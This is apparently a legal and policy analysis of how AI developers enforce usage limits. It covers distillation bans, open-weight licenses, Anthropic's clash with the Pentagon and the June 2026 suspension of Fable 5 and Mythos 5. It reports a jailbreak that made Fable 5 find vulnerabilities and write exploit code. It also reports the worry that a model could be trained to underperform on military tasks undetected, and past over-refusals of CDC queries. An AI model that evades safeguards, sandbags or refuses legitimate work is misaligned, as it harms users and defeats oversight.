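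Cutting off a customer is also harder when the customer buys through a cloud marketplace. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's usage policy covers these customers too, but the cloud provider may hold the account and some of the evidence. Amazon, for example, runs its own abuse checks on Bedrock. Anthropic may therefore need help from a company that earns money from the same customer.

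Cutting off access is often the only remedy that works quickly. Anthropic would get little from suing most violators, since its own commercial terms limit damages. A court might refuse to apply those limits to fraud, but Anthropic would still have to find the people behind the fake accounts and collect the money, possibly in China.

Better detection can substantially reduce copying. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. This is a more useful measure than the number of bans, because it estimates how much of the forbidden work still gets through. But the estimate comes from Anthropic, which can't count copying it doesn't detect, and distillers will presumably adapt.

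Even a perfectly enforced Anthropic ban covers only Anthropic's own models. FoloToy and Cursor had other models available when OpenAI cut them off. A cutoff works best against someone who needs the strongest model for a difficult task, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software, and who can't get equal help elsewhere. It does little against someone who wants scam emails or propaganda, which many weaker models can write.

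### Models that customers have already downloaded

A laboratory can't cut off people who have downloaded its model. Meta's license for its Llama models allows it to terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, after which "you shall delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Meta has to rely on the user to delete the files, because it can't remove them from someone else's computer. It may never learn about the breach unless the user publishes something or connects the model to a public product.

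In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them connected to the military, had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized. But Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers, because they already had the model. With a hosted model like Claude, the laboratory could at least have closed the researchers' accounts and forced them to look for new ones.

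A license can still influence some users, but it works best on companies with assets and a reputation to protect, which are the users least likely to cause a catastrophe. A bank that received a termination notice from Meta, for example, would probably delete the model, because Meta could otherwise sue it for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

Some licenses don't even give the developer a right to object. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The license has no list of forbidden uses and no termination clause, so someone who runs R1 on their own computer to commit a crime doesn't violate the license by doing so.

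Anthropic's case against distillation is stronger than its commercial motives might suggest. As long as only Claude has a dangerous ability, Anthropic can cut off a customer's access to it, though imperfectly. If another laboratory copies the ability into its own model and publishes the weights, neither company can take it back.

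## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

Anthropic closes tens of thousands of accounts a day, but it has no such control over the US military. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so. One version of the label was still in force in late November.

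### A contract with two forbidden uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most of the usual rules for government purchasing. The Pentagon had committed to spend far less than the maximum. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists about $2 million for Anthropic's agreement.

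A lawsuit made public more than 400 pages of heavily redacted paperwork from the four deals. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and to forecast the dangers their own future models might pose. So the Pentagon was paying Anthropic partly for its judgment about what AI could not yet do safely.

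Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

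Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not directly see how the military used its model. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring system could not block anything. The Intercept reports that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. In practice, Anthropic had little more control over a deployed Claude than Meta has over a downloaded Llama model.

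The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in place.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a Lawfare analysis, that he also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That could cover a model's built-in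 refusals as well as the wording of its contract.

Anthropic agreed to give up all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei explained that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also objected on political grounds, because it believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose.

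Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

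Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months so the military could change suppliers smoothly.

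Anthropic received two formal letters on March 4, each relying on a different law. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What each side could do without a security label

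The Pentagon had easier ways to stop using Claude. The US government can normally terminate a contract for convenience. It usually pays for the work done and reasonable wind-down costs, but not for the supplier's expected future profits. An other transaction agreement has no such rule by default, so the right to terminate depends on what the parties negotiated. Anthropic's clause is not public, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

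A termination would have ended only Anthropic's own contract. The designation also affected the companies that build Claude into products for the military, and it showed everyone else that the government considered Anthropic dangerous. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so the designation could cost it far more than losing the contract would have.

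Anthropic was free to refuse the new terms, since an ordinary supplier has no duty to sign a contract. Withdrawing from a contract already in force is much harder. Tillipman explains that under the standard rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and claim money afterward. Under an other transaction agreement, the contractor's rights depend on the agreement's text.

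Even a clear right to withdraw might have been of little use. Suppose Anthropic had learned in March that a military unit was using Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale. The news would probably have come from a journalist or a whistleblower, after the surveillance had begun. Anthropic could have given notice, but it could not have switched off the copy of Claude running on a classified network. It would have had to ask a judge to make the military stop during a war. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Tillipman writes that "termination may not be available" in national security.

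The Defense Production Act of 1950 could have been one of those powers. It lets the government require companies to put national defense orders ahead of their other work. It is disputed whether the Act can also force a company to supply a product without its usual safety limits, and this case has not settled the question because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

### How a possible refusal became a security risk

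Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum, citing Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also described an episode involving Palantir, a defense contractor that runs Claude for the military. By his account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Press reports linked the episode to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

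Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon had feared that a supplier with strong views about the use of its product might disable or alter it when the military needed it most. This would be a serious danger if Anthropic could do so remotely, because soldiers could lose a tool in the middle of an operation, but by August the government no longer relied on that claim.

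The government's remaining argument was about future versions of Claude. The military will need newer models, and Anthropic could in theory train them to refuse certain military tasks or do them badly. The Pentagon might not notice, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

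The government conceded to Lin that the same technical worry applies to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their own models, and the Pentagon can't fully inspect those either. The government said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

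| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a law on military purchasing | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| What counts as a risk, in the court's reading | Sabotage by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
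| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the court refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's March order also stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's social media announcements. She thought the government's conduct looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. She also found that the government had not given Anthropic proper notice or shown an emergency that would excuse the lack of notice. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that she doubted the security concerns because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for over a year.

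Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. But at the hearing, the government's lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and under this particular designation could even use it as a general tool for writing military software. The government appealed the injunction on April 2. The next day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, restored Anthropic's products.

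Less than a week later, the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in place while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In the order, as quoted by MeriTalk, they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal but agreed to hear the case quickly.

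At the argument on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, more worried about the future, told Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", so a promise about the current Claude could not settle the matter. Dunbar replied that a government that distrusted a supplier could stop buying from it, and that Congress required agencies to consider such milder measures first.

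On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing in advance and misused Section 3252. Her most persuasive evidence was the government's behavior, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. Right after the announcements, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here". By the time of the ruling, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal.

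The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) details the opinion, which Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case either, because the company shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using old ones forever.

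The majority also rejected milder alternatives, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It treated any failure to give early notice as harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond, and Hegseth turned the company down on June 3.

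In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" has a narrower meaning in this law because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She read it as requiring deception and an intention to subvert the product, and as not covering a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

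The two main rulings don't formally contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But together the rulings are awkward for Anthropic, because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also criticized the uncertainty the ruling creates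 for contractors (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

The court had not decided on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, though the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent.

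### What the Pentagon lost by dropping Claude

Replacing Claude took the military longer than Hegseth's announcement implied. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 11 the Pentagon had still not moved all its classified AI work off Claude, judging by the headline of Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

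The delay partly supports the Pentagon's argument, because a sudden withdrawal could do real damage if the military needs more than half a year to replace a supplier. But Anthropic had offered to help with the switch, and nothing in the published court record suggests that it tried to cut the military off during those months. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military was still using Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban.

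The dispute has not ruined Anthropic, which takes in far more in a quarter than the whole contract could have paid. Its survival doesn't prove Hegseth's threats were harmless, because Lin had blocked the broadest of them since the spring. A smaller supplier that earned most of its money from military work probably couldn't have waited for a court ruling, and might have given in by the February deadline.

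### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The full contract is secret, but OpenAI has disclosed some of the contract's language, which Tillipman compares with what Anthropic reportedly wanted.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI has disclosed |
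|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful uses except two | Any lawful use, within limits set by existing law and policy |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Limits that refer to law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic, with power to enforce them | Mainly the Pentagon |
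| Technical control | None over Claude once deployed | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems |

The main difference is who decides what the limits mean. Suppose the Pentagon wants to combine commercially available location data on millions of Americans, and its lawyers approve the plan. Anthropic could have objected that this was mass surveillance, whatever the lawyers thought. OpenAI would have to argue that the Pentagon had misread the law, and would probably get an answer months or years after the surveillance began.

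The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. If an AI system searching foreign data also produces profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could say it did not intend to create them. OpenAI added the surveillance language only after a public backlash. It also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

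OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic to enforce its limits technically. It says it controls access to the model, runs software that checks for forbidden uses and can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman considers this perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could stop a forbidden use before it happens. But it is unclear who would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

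This arrangement fits poorly with the case against Anthropic. A supplier that runs the model itself and can block requests has far more power to stop the military from using it than Anthropic had over a deployed copy of Claude. On the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI's safety systems might well count as a supply chain risk too. The Pentagon can answer that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, promised to support all lawful uses. But then the supply chain risk label depends at least as much on whether a supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms as on what the supplier could technically do.

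The contract documents do not make clear how far OpenAI's control goes. The February 27 amendment includes a section titled "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, though it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Another document described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told the reporters that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon now says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The document at least shows that someone at the Pentagon wanted OpenAI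 to remove most refusals.

It is also unclear what OpenAI can do if the Pentagon breaks the limits. The published accounts of the contract text do not show a termination clause. Tillipman argues that even a strong right to terminate would come too late, since OpenAI could use it only after the Pentagon had done what the contract forbade. OpenAI would then have to withdraw from everything, including cyber defense and logistics, to protest one misuse. Its ability to block a single request is probably more useful, provided the Pentagon lets OpenAI keep it.

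In May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had accepted the same basic permission, "any lawful use", in classified settings, according to Claw Times, which cites the Guardian. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude, but not AI in general, out of the forbidden uses.

### A draft rule against refusals

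The GSA has proposed something similar for civilian agencies. Its draft contract clause would require suppliers to permit use for any lawful government purpose, and would prohibit an AI system from refusing to produce answers or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Tillipman described the clause as a draft in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the GSA has adopted it since.

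The GSA has a legitimate problem to solve. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public health agency may need to ask about dangerous diseases in ways that would look alarming from an anonymous user. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

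The draft clause would go much further than fixing mistakes like this. Models learn to refuse during training, so a supplier might have to build a separate version for the government. It is also hard to tell which refusals come from a "discretionary" policy. If Anthropic trains Claude not to choose targets because Claude makes too many errors, Anthropic could call this a technical limit and the government could call it a policy. A supplier could at least try to negotiate under the Pentagon's approach, but a standard clause would probably deny smaller suppliers that chance.

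### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that elections make military decisions accountable. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war, and Congress can forbid a particular use, but neither can remove Anthropic's board. If every supplier added its own limits, the military would have to follow a different set of private rules for each product. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk to operations even if the supplier means no harm.

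Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies could make decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Khlaaf was objecting to companies choosing safeguards as well as removing them. When companies make these decisions, they can permit a use for money as well as forbid one on principle.

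Anthropic's best argument is that it asked only to decide what it would sell. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a dangerous task may refuse to supply it for that task, even if the task is legal. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it probably knew more than the Pentagon about how the model fails. It never claimed a right to approve individual operations, and it accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. A lawful use can also be unsafe. The law might allow the use of an autonomous weapon that works well, but that doesn't make Claude reliable enough to control one.

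Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger than its political one, but it may not last. If a later Claude could identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, Anthropic would have to drop its objection to autonomous weapons or defend it on moral grounds. Its objection to mass surveillance is already partly about how much power a government should have over its citizens, a question on which an AI company has no special expertise. Like any company, though, Anthropic is still free to refuse work it finds wrong.

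These two positions can mostly coexist. The Pentagon can insist on its terms and buy from companies that accept them, and Anthropic can refuse and lose the business. Neither position requires the government to label the supplier a security threat. They would conflict if a system were so important and so hard to replace that a supplier's refusal left the country vulnerable. The military's slow move away from Claude suggests that it was closer to this situation than it should have been. But better planning and a second supplier would reduce such dependence without punishing a company for refusing.

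### Contracts in place of law

The rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from private agreements between the government and individual companies, an arrangement Tillipman calls "regulation by contract". She thinks the argument over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI overlooks this larger problem. The agreements bind only their parties, and legislators never debated them. How well they work depends on details that outsiders rarely know, such as whether the developer deals with the Pentagon directly or through a contractor like Palantir. She argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons instead.

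Public law would fix several weaknesses of Anthropic's limits. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the ban would apply to every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not escape it by changing suppliers. Inspectors and congressional committees could have legal powers to find out what the military was doing, so nobody would need to rely on a company that couldn't see it. But Congress would have to pass such a law, and the executive branch would still be the first to interpret it. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits that go beyond what existing law requires.

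Anthropic's refusal also had an effect outside its own contract. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting its position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Within days, Altman announced the new surveillance terms in a memo he posted on X. No legal or government review had prompted the change, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could presumably agree to reverse it as quickly.

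## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court, the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for every customer that night. The public got Fable 5 back 19 days later. The order was based on export law, not a contract, but Anthropic's standard contracts let it comply and leave its customers to bear the resulting losses.

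### A Friday afternoon

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

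At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models because of a national security threat, which they didn't describe. They gave the company 90 minutes before they imposed licensing restrictions, according to an Axios report retold in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had arrived at 5:21 p.m.

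The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), instead counts the 90 minutes from the letter. The Axios version fits better with Anthropic's statement that the order took effect immediately. If the Axios version is right, Anthropic had 90 minutes to act voluntarily and no grace period after that. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models late the same day.

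Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because export law can treat sharing technology with them as sending it to their home countries. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

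Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could have blocked users by location, but that would have cut off Americans abroad and missed foreign nationals in the United States. Checking every Fable 5 user's citizenship documents would have taken far longer than an afternoon, since Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
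| June 9 to June 12 | The general public | A small group of security partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | Approved US organizations, including their foreign employees |
| From July 1 | The public, at first only through Anthropic's own services | Approved US organizations, with more partners to follow |

Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

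### Whether the danger justified the order

In the letter, the government cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A report by Amazon researchers prompted it to act. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors and cloud providers, so it may well have had contract rights it could have used, but nobody has reported that it tried to.

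Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had revealed no ability unique to Fable 5. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did little to keep this ability from attackers.

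Security executives made the same argument in an open letter on Sunday, June 14. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 people had signed by Tuesday, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief.

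The risk of a more serious jailbreak gave the government a better argument than the jailbreak already found. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", a stronger claim than its supporters made in the open letter. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and outsiders had found a gap in them within three days of the release. Anthropic's tests showed that this jailbreak was minor, but they couldn't rule out a serious one later, and officials could reasonably have worried about that.

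That worry might have justified a short suspension of Fable 5 while experts checked the report. It is a much weaker reason for suspending Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Some were using it to find flaws in their own systems. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the restriction left them even less.

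The government has not publicly explained how serious a jailbreak must be before it will act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to be part of a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that requiring every laboratory to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

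### An uncertain legal basis

Lawyers doubted that the government had the power it used. The export bureau had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests the bureau may not already have had that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

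Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is hard to classify access as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could argue that access is equivalent to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. But the export rules don't treat ordinary finished software as if it were its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from the software to the code.

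Anthropic didn't have to settle this question before cutting off its customers. Its standard terms allow it to suspend service if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to continue, and a signed letter threatening criminal penalties is a good reason to believe that. Even if a court later found the order unlawful, a customer would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken the contract. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23.

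### What Anthropic promised to get the models back

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so.

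Anthropic said that, as its side of the settlement, it offered the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It said it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier mistakenly blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

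Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak would score high if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion, at least by Anthropic's own results. A score on this scale could be a better trigger for suspending a model than the phrase "should circumstances change", especially if someone other than the laboratory did the scoring.

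The settlement did not produce general rules. Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane reports that officials had until August 1 to work out the details, but that the deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Two days after the deadline, five senators asked the administration what standard it used to restrict a model and how a company could challenge the decision.

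### How standard contracts moved the loss to customers

Three months before the order, researchers at Queen Mary University of London finished comparing 20 standard contracts for services like these. The contracts came from 13 suppliers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, *Chat Ts&Cs*, 2026). *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, applies their findings to the June order. Millard is also senior counsel at Bristows, according to SCL's *Chat Ts&Cs* (2026).

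Many suppliers reserve a right to suspend service where the law requires it. Anthropic would have had to obey the order even without such a clause, and a court would probably have excused any resulting breach of contract. But the clause removed most of the doubt, so Anthropic could suspend service that evening without negotiating with customers or working out what it might owe them.

Government orders also often count as force majeure, an event that excuses the supplier from providing the service. Bristows notes that it usually doesn't excuse the customer from paying. Suppose a company has committed to spend $1 million a month on AI, and half its work needs a model that is unavailable for 19 days of a 30-day month. If it can't use another model instead, it pays about $317,000 for service it never receives.

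Some suppliers also keep a list of supported countries, which they can change during the contract. This would have helped Anthropic if the government had banned sales to particular countries, but it didn't help with an order based on nationality. Other suppliers make the customer promise to comply with export law, although Bristows argues that this understates the supplier's part in compliance. Few customers could have known on June 11 that using Fable 5 might soon require a license.

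Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, also find that AI suppliers give themselves the power to change any of their terms unilaterally. Customers may therefore have even weaker rights by the next suspension.

Most of Anthropic's business customers probably didn't pay for the suspended models, because they pay by usage. They mainly lost time, since a firm that had built a product around Fable 5 during its three days on the market had to switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, test everything again and explain the change to its own customers. Businesses that had paid Anthropic in advance for a subscription or a minimum amount had more reason to complain about the bill. Anthropic also lost sales, but customers who switched to its older models were still paying it.

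### Why it took hours

Anthropic withdrew the models within hours of the letter. Microsoft took 50 days to act against Unit 8200, and SpaceX would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking back the computing power it provides. The threat of prosecution explains much of Anthropic's speed, but Anthropic was also able to comply quickly because customers used the models over the internet and never received a copy.

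Stopping the models seems to have been simpler than restarting them, though the cloud platforms that sell Claude complicated the process only slightly. Anthropic withdrew the models for all customers at once, but restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

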